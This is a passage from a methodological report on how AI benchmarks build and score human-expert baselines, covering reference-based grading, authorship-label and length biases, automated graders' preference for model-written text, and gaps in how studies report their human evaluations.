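A grader can also check an answer against separate points taken from the reference, which may bring its scores closer to those of experts. Zubaer and colleagues report that DeCE, a method of this kind, had a correlation of 0.78 with expert judgments on a legal task, compared with 0.35 for ordinary scoring of whole answers.

Finally, a formula can compare the two texts directly. Some formulas, such as ROUGE, count the words the texts share. Embedding methods turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measure how close the lists are. These methods are fast and cheap, but they can penalize a good answer for its wording.

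### Matching checklists in ExpertLongBench

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 tasks of 11 kinds, such as summarizing court cases and writing clinical notes. Each task has a human-written reference, and each kind of task has a checklist that experts wrote or validated. The checklist for court cases has 26 items, including the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought.

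For most tasks, GPT-4o extracts whatever the reference contains on each checklist item, and Qwen2.5-72B does the same for the document being graded. GPT-4o then compares the two entries for each item and decides whether each contains everything in the other.

Precision is the share of items for which the reference contains everything the model wrote. Recall is the share for which the model's document contains everything in the reference. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

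F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here is how this would work for the letter of complaint about the washing machine, with a checklist of five items:

| Item | Adviser's letter (reference) | Model's letter | Reference contains the model's entry | Model's letter contains the reference's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Date and price | Date | Yes | No |
| Fault | Won't drain | Won't drain | Yes | Yes |
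| Legal basis | Consumer law | Consumer law and the manufacturer's guarantee | No | Yes |
| Remedy | Free repair | Free repair, or a refund if that fails | No | Yes |
| Deadline | 14 days | 21 days | No | No |

Precision is 2/5, or 40%, and recall is 3/5, or 60%, so F1 is 48%. The only clear flaw in the model's letter is that it omits the price. The letter loses precision for mentioning the guarantee and the refund, which could both help the customer, and gets no credit for a deadline that may be as reasonable as the adviser's.

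In Ruan and colleagues' 2025 preprint, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average F1 of the 11 models tested, at 26.8 out of 100. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 15 models, with 33.4. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

The preprint also found that models wrote something relevant to more than 67% of the checklist items. The researchers concluded that much of this content was incorrect. That is plausible for court cases, where naming a different legal basis is usually an error. But another task is writing educational feedback, and two good teachers might comment on different things, so a low F1 on that task could mean that the model's feedback was bad or just different from the expert's.

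The extraction step also lowers scores somewhat. On four kinds of task, Qwen's checklists matched GPT-4o's with an F1 of 90.1, so even an exact copy of the reference might score about 90 instead of 100.

### Grading long answers in LFQA-E

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tests how well automated graders use a reference, with 7,323 comparisons based on 1,618 questions. In each comparison, the grader sees a question, a reference and two answers, and either picks the answer that better covers the reference's key points or calls a tie. The researchers made the choices hard by pairing student answers that had similar marks, forum answers that had similar numbers of votes, and answers from models of similar strength.

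Teachers and professors wrote the Chinese references for exams. The English references are top-ranked answers from a Reddit forum, which the researchers kept only if two experts both approved them, so the people who wrote them may not be experts.

Three people with doctorates chose correctly 79.9% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5, 57.5% for GPT-4o and 52.6% for ROUGE. The models were least accurate on ties. GPT-4o was the best of seven models at recognizing them, but it identified only 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% of those in Chinese.

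The 79.9% measures how well people grade answers, so it is not a baseline for how well they write them. Other people made the correct choices using the same references, so graders score higher by judging closeness to the reference.

### Tests of graders with and without references

All the graders in LFQA-E had a reference, so the study can't show how much references help. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, varied the reference and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with detailed answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts then judged whether models' answers were correct. Automated graders saw one correct and one incorrect answer at a time and had to pick the correct one.

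The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts in the paper's first version, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions GPT-4o couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

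A 2026 revision changes the middle row slightly, to 0.86 and 0.16. The human reference made the most difference when GPT-4o didn't know the answer, because the reference gave it a correct answer to compare each response with.

Most of the benefit came from the references being correct rather than from humans having written them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement in the revised paper was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. Agreement fell to 0.21 when the researchers edited the human references to make them wrong. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found incorrect answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with MT-Bench.

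These effects would probably be smaller on open-ended tasks. The researchers chose questions with unambiguous answers, and the experts saw the same references as the graders, which by itself would bring their judgments closer.

*HREF* avoids both problems. Its instructions include brainstorming and creative writing, and its four annotators per comparison never saw the human-written references. The graders' agreement with the annotators changed much less:

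| Grader | Without a reference | With a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B version | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1, smallest version | 58.7% | 56.8% |

There was also less room to improve, because a single annotator agreed with the majority of the other three only 67.0% of the time. The smallest model did worse with references, perhaps because it wasn't capable enough to use them properly.

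The effect of references varied by task. For the larger Llama, they raised agreement by 8.2 percentage points on questions about a supplied text and by 6.2 points on tasks such as writing a poem, but lowered it by 2.8 points on brainstorming and by 5.0 on fact checking. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each type of task had only about 160 comparisons on average. The final benchmark uses references only for the types of task where they helped, which raised the larger Llama's agreement to 69.4%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the methods using the same comparisons they used to measure agreement.

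References can do more harm when graders check summaries. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested an automated grader on finding factual errors in news summaries. Giving it a correct reference summary did not improve its balanced accuracy, which was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 with nothing to check against (0.5 is chance). Giving it the original article increased the share of its reported errors that were real, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A summary leaves out most of an article, so the grader may have treated true statements as errors because the reference didn't mention them. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer.

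### Full marks by construction

The best of 32 models on *GPBam* scored 76.42. The sample solutions scored 100 because the graders compared each one with itself, so the gap of about 24 points doesn't show how far the model is behind human lawyers. A law professor who solved the same case independently might rely on different provisions or develop some arguments further, and would probably score less than 100.

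Scores on *GPBam* also rose with the overlap between the provisions a model cited and those in the sample solution (a correlation of 0.94 across models). This could mean that better models find the right law, but the same pattern would appear if graders took points off for valid arguments based on other provisions.

An expert can fall well short of full marks even when the standard is a rubric instead of a complete answer. One task in *FrontierFinance* (2026) was to build a financial model of Cisco's purchase of Splunk. Expert graders gave a human expert's work 77.5%, Claude Opus 4.6's 72.9% and GPT-5.4's 69.9%. The expert took 20 hours and each model took less than 45 minutes. Treating full marks as the human level would put Claude 27.1 points below it, but Claude was only 4.6 points below the expert. This is one task, so it can't show how experts perform in general.

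A study can use expert material for grading and still measure human performance separately. *GreekBarBench* (2025), which is based on the Greek bar exam, compares models with human experts' exam performance. All except one of the tested models passed, but none reached the human average. An automated grader scored the models, so the size of the gap also depends on whether that grader was as strict as the people who marked the human answers.

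A single reference also limits how good a model can appear. Once a model writes better letters than the adviser, further improvements make its letters less like hers and can lower its score. Models that imitate the adviser would then rank above models that give better advice.

Models can also lose points for being less specific than the reference. In a benchmark of questions about legislation, *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers as correct, but an automated grader accepted 62.1%. The grader rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted answers that people rejected in 0.9%. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required. Nearly all of these errors lower the score, so adding more questions wouldn't cancel them out.

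### Several references, flexible rubrics and a second expert

Graders can allow for different good answers by using several references. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), people counted a short answer as correct if it meant the same as any of the references. This rule is too strict for long documents, because a good letter might combine one adviser's legal argument with another's proposed remedy. Graders can instead compare each checklist item with all the references and accept a match with any of them.

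Suppose a second adviser's letter differs from the first only in mentioning the guarantee and setting a 21-day deadline. The model's letter matches one of the references on both points, so its precision rises from 40% to 80%, its recall from 60% to 80% and its F1 from 48% to 80%, even though the letter itself hasn't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of references. Each extra reference also takes expert time. Ruan and colleagues estimate that a proficient lawyer needs more than ten hours to summarize a complex case.

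A rubric can also allow for alternatives directly, for example by awarding the point for any deadline between 7 and 30 days instead of requiring the adviser's 14. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the automated grader receives a rubric, a sample answer from the instructor's solution, and a reminder that some questions about business cases have no objectively correct answer. Despite the reminder, the sample answer may influence the grader, as the reference summaries did in the study by Kumar and colleagues. Grading the same answers with and without the sample would measure this influence. Even a flexible rubric has limits, because its authors can't anticipate every good answer and no answer can earn more than full marks.

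Measuring how well people do under reference-based grading requires a second expert to complete the same tasks and graders to compare that work with the first expert's. The second expert could score far below 100%. Suppose a case has 20 equally relevant facts and a summary has room for 10. Two experts who choose their facts independently will have 5 in common on average. If graders count individual facts, the second expert's precision, recall and F1 will all be about 50%. A model that scores 50% then matches the second expert, even though its score looks low.

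When three experts answer the same question, each answer can be scored against the other two, so the baseline doesn't depend on one person's choices. The models also need to be scored against two references at a time, because extra references raise scores.

This is a true human baseline, but it measures closeness to other experts' answers rather than quality. A model that ignored the length limit and listed all 20 facts would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 of 67% would beat the second expert's 50%, although its summary would be twice as long as the reader wanted. A model can also score well by giving the most typical answer. Similarly, the larger Llama in *HREF* agreed with the annotators slightly more often than they agreed with one another, perhaps because it was better at predicting the majority's choice without being a better judge of the answers. To find out whether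 the experts or the model wrote better summaries, scorers would have to judge both without treating either as the standard.

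## Experiments on what shifts the human score

Even when scorers judge human and model answers on equal terms, details of the procedure can change the result. Scorers may know or guess who wrote an answer, reward length, or be language models that favor certain kinds of answers. The writers' time, pay and tools also matter. Experiments that vary one detail at a time have measured some of these effects.

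### Telling scorers who wrote the text

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested how authorship labels affect judgments of short fiction. The researchers took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one small incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version in each style. The 556 participants saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

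| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | Language models choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same in every condition, so the labels alone caused the difference between the correct-label and swapped-label results, which was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for language models. The prompt for an automated grader therefore shouldn't reveal who wrote an answer, for example by calling one text "the expert's letter".

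Part of the effect on people may be due to Queneau's reputation, because the human label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test only on language models, using plainer labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a similar effect. A poetry experiment that *Beauty Is Human* (2026) re-analyzes has the same weakness, since its human label named a well-known poet.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran a much larger test, with 16 experiments and 27,491 people, for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. Ratings dropped by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried to reduce the drop by humanizing the AI and by presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing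 worked reliably.

*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short stories. Stories labeled as human-written averaged 4.72 and those labeled as AI-written averaged 4.52, a difference of about 4%. This is compatible with the 6.2% drop in the larger project. The study had only about 250 participants in three groups, so the difference has a margin of error of roughly 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 that a 6.2% drop would produce.

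Labels may matter less for factual writing. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that UK readers trusted an article's accuracy less when it had an AI label, but it also lists earlier experiments in which labels had no significant effect on perceived credibility or quality. Professionals who check an answer against a rubric may be harder to sway than people giving an overall impression.

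When labels showing whether a person or a model wrote an answer affect scores, they usually lower the marks of model answers. A study that shows scorers these labels will therefore tend to overstate how well people do relative to models. Removing the labels prevents this only if scorers can't work out the source from the answer itself.

### Recognizing model text without a label

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had freelancers read articles of under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half by language models. The four freelancers who rarely or never used AI for writing recognized 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles but mistook about 52% of the human articles for AI, so they were close to guessing. The five who often used AI for writing recognized 92.7% and mistook 3.3% of the human articles for AI. Their majority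 vote was wrong about one article out of 300.

Scorers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they can do this. On a scale from 1 to 5, the four who performed close to chance rated their confidence at 4.03 on average, compared with 4.39 for the frequent users. How often scorers use AI for writing is a better guide.

If guessing that AI wrote a text has the same effect as an AI label, these figures give a rough estimate of the bias in a study that hides the source. Scorers who frequently use AI would apply the 6.2% penalty to 92.7% of model answers and 3.3% of human ones, which would lower the model's average by about 5.5% relative to the human average. For a model averaging 1.5 out of 2, that is 0.08 points, or seven times the experts' lead on POLLUX. With scorers who rarely use AI, the loss would be about 0.3%.

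Scorers' own guesses about whether AI wrote a text may affect their scores less than a label does. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), scorers thought AI had written 42% of the descriptions that people had written alone, but the researchers saw no sign that these mistakes affected the marks. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), most raters had a hunch about which of two scientific texts a language model had revised, but they still tended to prefer the revised one, especially for clarity and excitement. Readers may care less about who wrote a functional text than about who wrote a story.

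Disguising the model's text is unlikely to solve the problem. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase its articles and told o1-pro, a stronger model, to write in a more human way. The majority vote of the five frequent users still identified all of these articles. These users relied partly on words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial", and partly on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. One of the five, however, recognized about 93% of the paraphrased articles but only 17% of o1-pro's, because informal writing misled this person. Models have changed a lot since, so someone who was good at spotting model text in 2025 may not be now.

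Researchers could have a language model rewrite the human answers too, as Si and colleagues did with research proposals. This should hide the source better, but the writers' own style would be lost. Researchers could instead ask scorers to guess the source after marking. If the scorers guess no better than chance, hiding the source worked.

If scorers are good at guessing whether a human or an AI wrote a text, it is harder to measure how much their guesses affect their marks. Comparing the marks of scorers who thought a text was human with the marks of those who thought it was AI may not isolate this effect, because a high mark could be the cause of the guess instead of its result. *Beauty Is Human* argues that people who love a work tend to conclude that a human made it.

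### Answer length and formatting

OpenAI estimated its length adjustment from medical replies. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured how length affects scores on tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each of the benchmark's 80 tasks has roughly 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria written by experts. They ran GPT-5 on half of the tasks at three verbosity settings and had an automated grader mark the reports.

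| Verbosity | Mean length (characters) | Score | Points gained per 500 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,732 | 62.2 | – |
| Medium | 5,388 | 65.2 | 0.9 |
| High | 7,133 | 66.3 | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues call the effect minimal because it is mostly within the standard deviation between runs. But each score is an average of 16 runs, so the 3-point gain from low to medium is more than five times its standard error. The gain from medium to high is less certain.

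Extra length brought less and less benefit, so a fixed length penalty can overcorrect. Applying OpenAI's HealthBench Professional penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, with the medium reports as the standard length, would reverse the order, giving scores of 67.1 for low verbosity, 65.2 for medium and 61.2 for high. The effect of length also depends on the subject. Going from medium to low verbosity lowered GPT-5's score by 7 points in physics but did not lower it in consulting.

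Experts often write answers much shorter than any of these reports, such as the 94-word answers in WHBench. If the first few hundred words earn the most points, rubrics like this put human writers at a larger disadvantage than the table suggests, and a correction estimated from models' longer reports won't account for that.

Giving human and model writers the same target length avoids having to estimate a correction for length. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) did this when comparing human-written abstracts of scientific papers with model-written ones. Without a limit, the models' abstracts were two to three times as long. With a target in the prompt, the lengths were roughly equal and people still chose GPT-4's abstract 61% of the time, so length can't be the main reason for that preference. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found something similar when people edited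 abstracts without being told their source. They changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones.

Formatting can distort marks on criteria meant to measure something else. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two automated graders with experts on 320 news summaries. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but for fluency it was −0.42 and −0.11, worse than chance. All the summaries were in lowercase, and the researchers suspect that their rubric's instruction to look for formatting problems may have led the graders to mark down fluent sentences for missing capitals. Untrained crowd workers also did worse than chance on fluency, at −0.39, so the rubric probably isn't the whole explanation.

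Models' headings and bullet points could affect marks in the same way. Rubric writers can reduce this risk by giving formatting its own criterion and asking scorers to ignore it when they score the others. None of these experiments changed the formatting while keeping the words the same, so they don't show how much formatting affects human scores.

### Whether automated graders favor model text

Laurito and colleagues also tested whether language models prefer text written by language models. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own. These models then compared a human-written description with a model-written one of the same item and recommended one. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of text, made the same kind of choice without knowing which description a model had written.

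In the table, GPT-4 wrote all the model texts. The last row repeats the unlabeled result from Haverals and Martin.

| Text | People choosing the model's text | Language models choosing the model's text | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Style exercises | 55% | 49% | −6 |

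On product descriptions, replacing the human scorers with language models would turn a clear loss for GPT-4 into an overwhelming win. The size of the difference between human and model scorers is uncertain because there were so few human scorers, and because they could say they had no preference while the models had to pick one. When GPT-3.5 wrote the texts, the difference was 37 points for products and 11 for papers, but there was no difference for films.

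On the style exercises, the automated graders slightly preferred Queneau's text to the model's, so they don't always favor model text. There are several possible reasons. Queneau was a celebrated author, while the product descriptions came from an online shop. The graders were also judging something narrower, which passage fitted a named style rather than which item to recommend. And they may have seen Queneau's book in training. A result from one kind of writing may therefore not hold for another.

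Using a grader from a different company than the model being tested would probably do little against this bias toward model-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analyzed Laurito and colleagues' data to test whether each model favored its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how often all the models chose that text and how often that model chose model-written text in general. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so there may be no such effect. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and says that the question bears on its business, though the data are public.

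The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and other experiments do find that graders favor models from their own company. Żatuchin cites two experiments from 2026 in which graders raised the scores of related models by 3 to 12 points. Using a grader from another company still makes sense for comparing models, but it doesn't protect a human baseline from a preference that all the graders share.

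Rewriting answers in a common style may help more. Żatuchin describes a 2025 experiment by Z.-Y. Chen and colleagues in which this reduced graders' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. It is less clear whether it would also reduce a preference for model text over human text.

Showing each pair in both orders, as Laurito and colleagues did, can make a strong preference look mild. If a grader picks whichever text comes first for 80% of pairs and prefers the model's text in 90% of the rest, the model wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time. In the runs that Żatuchin could check, order decided the result for a median of 40% of items. Reporting those items separately would show how strong the grader's preference is on the others.

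### How closely automated graders match experts

ProfBench tests automated graders as well as models' reports. Experts marked reports by three models, o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1, on every criterion, and Wang and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of more than 40 automated graders. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.2 out of 100 for agreement, which suggests that roughly a fifth of its verdicts differed from the experts'. When two more experts re-marked 1,127 of the verdicts, the experts' agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, this means two experts disagreed at most about 4% of the time.

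Average scores can be accurate even when individual verdicts aren't, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. Wang and colleagues chose a version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the benchmark's grader, and its overall score for each of the three models was within 1.3 points of the experts' score.

ProfBench also measured favoritism with a bias index. For each of three models, it subtracted the experts' pass rate from the grader's, and the index is the gap between the highest and lowest results. GPT-4.1's pass rate was 5.5 points above the experts' for o3, 5.0 for Grok 4 and 4.6 for R1, so its bias index was only 0.9. That is good enough for ranking the three models. But if GPT-4.1 marked human reports exactly as experts do, those reports would score about 5 points too low relative to the models', and the index wouldn't show it. ProfBench has no human reports, so it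 can't test for this.

In other studies, the errors mostly go in one direction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that between 88% and 99.5% of automated graders' errors on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, were scores below the human one. By contrast, in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o scored all of the language models' answers to a Polish legal exam higher than the official committee did. The two agreed fairly well on style, but GPT-4o missed many of the legal weaknesses that the committee found.

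A grader that was harsh on people's writing and generous to models' would make the human baseline too low and the models' scores too high. These two results don't prove that such graders exist, because the tasks and rubrics were different. Automated graders may instead be strict about language errors and lenient about law, whoever wrote the answer.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, compared automated graders with non-experts, whom studies often hire because they are cheaper. It measured how far each grader's marks were from the experts' on average, as a share of the scale.

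| Grader | School students' essays | A model's biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexperts | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 26.3% |

On essays, GPT-4.1's scores were significantly closer to the experts' scores than the nonexperts' were. On biology, its lead wasn't significant in the researchers' most cautious analysis. There were only three nonexperts for each set, so another three might have done better or worse. Still, replacing an automated grader with untrained people may not make a baseline more accurate.

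The graders in the table received the whole rubric in one prompt, and more elaborate methods usually did worse. When a language model split the essay rubric into smaller criteria, GPT-4o's error rose from 11.9% to 15.5%. ProfBench also relies on many small criteria, but experts wrote them for each task. The biology questions also came with lists of specific items to look for, and checking these one at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% but didn't help GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. Splitting a rubric is probably most useful when experts have written a concrete list and the grader is weak.

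High overall agreement can also hide lower agreement on work from some sources. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people graded work that participants had produced with help from different models. The graders did not know which model had helped. An automated grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, but agreed more closely on work done with Claude than on work done with GPT models.

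For a human baseline, the best check is to have experts mark a random sample of both the human and the model answers and to measure the grader's error separately for each:

corrected lead = measured lead − (error on model answers − error on human answers)

Suppose an automated grader gives a model 66 and the experts 62, so the model leads by 4 points. In the sample, the grader marks the model's answers 3 points too high and the human answers 2 points too low. Together these errors inflate the model's lead by 5 points. The corrected lead is 4 − 5 = −1, so the experts are slightly ahead. The sample has to be large enough to estimate both errors well. If the grader's error varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 15 points, a sample of 100 answers of each kind gives the correction a margin of error of about 4 points, as large as the measured lead. With 400 of each, the margin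 would be about 2 points.

### Writers' time, pay and use of AI

The evidence about writers is much weaker. Some studies give writers unlimited time and others set a limit, but comparing their results can't show how time affects scores because the tasks and writers differ too. Declerck and colleagues suspected that pay has an effect, but that is also untested. Too little time or pay would presumably make people look worse at the tasks than they are.

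An experiment could randomly give some writers an hour and others an afternoon, or vary their pay. If answer quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 2, each group would need about 140 answers, as many as in POLLUX's whole human baseline, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1.

ProfBench shows what careful expert work involves, although its experts wrote tasks and criteria instead of answers. They had to pass a test first, spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, and were often paid more per hour than in a full-time job in their field. Even so, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. If experts' answers need improvement as often, a baseline built from first drafts would underestimate what the same people can do after a colleague's comments.

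Writers may not know which of their answers need more work. In the study of image descriptions, the descriptions that professionals wrote alone tended to get lower marks when the writers were more confident in them (a correlation of −0.33). A second expert's review is therefore a better check than asking writers whether they are satisfied.

Writers' use of AI can bias a human baseline in either direction. If some writers submit a chatbot's answer, the human average moves toward the model's. Suppose experts would average 1.7 on their own and the model averages 1.5. If 30% of the human answers came from that model, the human average would fall to 1.64 and the experts' lead would shrink from 0.20 to 0.14. If the model scored higher than the experts, the same copying would raise the human average and shrink the model's lead.

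Writers who use AI well can also do better against a model than unaided people, as in *Joules-to-GDP*. Suppose a model would match or beat unaided experts 60% of the time and experts with AI 30% of the time. If 30% of the writers secretly used AI, the model's measured rate would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%, which would overstate how well people do without AI.

Wang and colleagues banned language models at every stage of their experts' work, but a ban only works if people follow it. Readers like those in Russell and colleagues' study could check. Because a single reader makes mistakes, the share of answers that the reader flags needs a correction:

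share written by AI = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a frequent AI user flags 15% of the answers, the estimated share written with AI is (15% − 3.3%) ÷ (92.7% − 3.3%), or about 13%. A reader who rarely uses AI can't provide a useful estimate, because they would flag about 52% of the answers if nobody cheated and 57% if everybody did. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, so having five frequent users read 140 answers of similar length would cost about $1,400. In their study, the frequent users' majority vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, which matters when a flagged writer may lose pay.

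The five readers saw only articles written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Mixed writing is probably harder to detect. In the study of image descriptions, scorers thought that people alone had written 45% of the descriptions that professionals had produced with AI. A text editor that records each change would catch large pasted passages, but not a chatbot's answer retyped from a phone.

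## How studies report baselines and how capability claims use them

Readers can account for time limits, pay, AI use and scoring methods only if a study describes them. Several reviews have counted how often published studies report these details and found large gaps. These gaps matter most when developers or governments use expert scores to judge whether a model is dangerous.

### How many benchmarks have a human baseline

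Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a first screening by GPT-4o mini left 522 papers. Twenty-nine experts read these, kept 445 and recorded whether each one compared models with people. Of the 451 answers, 146 (32.4%) were yes and 305 were no. There are more answers than papers, probably because a few papers have two entries.

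Most of these benchmarks do not test writing. In 81.3% of them, researchers scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, and only 13.0% used any human ratings. Benchmarks that rely on human ratings could include a human baseline more or less often than the rest.

The *HumanVQA* audit covers 101 benchmarks of questions about images, most of which are not writing tasks. Of the 49 with a human baseline, 28 didn't report how many people took part. Only one reported a time limit, and only one reported the screen resolution.

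The researchers then measured how much such details matter, using questions from ten of these benchmarks. People answered 66.9% correctly when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. On one benchmark, V*, the published human accuracy was 98.95%, while people in the new study reached at most 60.6%, even though they chose between only two options. They couldn't zoom in on small details, which may explain much of the difference.

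### What papers report about scorers

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers describe human judgments of models' long answers. They read 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and checked each for 20 details that help others repeat a study, counting even vague mentions. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16, since some details don't apply to every study. The median paper reported 7, and only five papers reported more than 13.

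*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered more papers by using Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details. Its data include 2,667 tasks in which people labeled data, judged models' output or wrote texts, drawn from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. In a check on 41 papers that people had also coded, Gemini's labels agreed with the final human labels about as well as individual coders agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 and 0.59, respectively).

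The table compares the two reviews. Some figures in the last column come from adding up the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Detail reported | 284 papers, 2024–2025 | 2,667 tasks, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items judged or labeled | 85% | 86% |
| Number of people | 77% | 63% |
| Instructions | about 50% | 34% |
| Agreement between people | 46% | about 40% |
| Pay | 29% | 56% |

The reviews define some details differently. The second counted instructions only if readers could obtain them and repeat the task. Its figure for pay is higher partly because it includes unpaid work, such as judging by a paper's own authors. Some studies had only one scorer, so they had no agreement to report. But among the papers in the first review that had several scorers, only 51% reported agreement.

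Papers often say little about who scored the answers. In the first review, 29% of papers gave no background information about the scorers, and 65% didn't mention a recruitment platform. Among papers that gave some background, 50% used people they described as experts, 31% used students, and 13% used the paper's own authors, which is risky because authors may recognize their own system's answers.

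Kunilovskaya and colleagues report a more encouraging result, with information about expertise available for 86.5% of tasks. However, this includes 1,061 tasks that Gemini classified as needing no special knowledge. Of the other 1,606 tasks, 361 (22%) had no stated level of expertise. Expertise was also among the hardest details to extract, and Gemini matched the human labels only 53.1% of the time. The papers mention training for only 18.7% of tasks.

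Few papers let readers judge whether a difference in scores could be due to chance. Mei and colleagues found statistical measures such as confidence intervals in only 9% of papers, and no paper had calculated how many answers it needed. The median sample was 170. If marks on a scale from 0 to 2 have a standard deviation of 0.6, a sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 0.09, which is eight times the experts' lead on POLLUX.

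Only 305 of the 2,667 tasks measured human performance for comparison with a model. Papers described quality checks for these tasks less often than for building datasets, but more often than for judging models' output. An open-ended baseline requires people to write answers and to judge them, and the judging resembles the work for which papers described quality checks least often.

Reporting has improved. The share of tasks with usable instructions rose from 20% in 2018–2021 to 40% in 2022–2025. The conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in overall reporting that year, and progress slowed afterward.

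Human judgment is also becoming less common in research on long answers. Mei and colleagues used language models to sort papers from the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. By their count, 192 of 289 papers on long-form generation (66%) used human judgment in 2023, compared with 351 of 806 (44%) in 2025.

Careful researchers can still omit details or make reporting mistakes. Mei and colleagues, for example, report their coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% in their methods section but 73% in the sample paragraph they offer as a template for other researchers.

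*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public model results on 635 benchmarks. When several organizations had published comparable results, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A model close to the human baseline could therefore score above it in one organization's report and below it in another's.

### What STREAM asks for

AI developers publish a report, often called a system card or model card, with most major models. Many of these reports include tests of whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for describing such tests. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting all its requirements.

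These are the main requirements for a human baseline whose answers need human scorers:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
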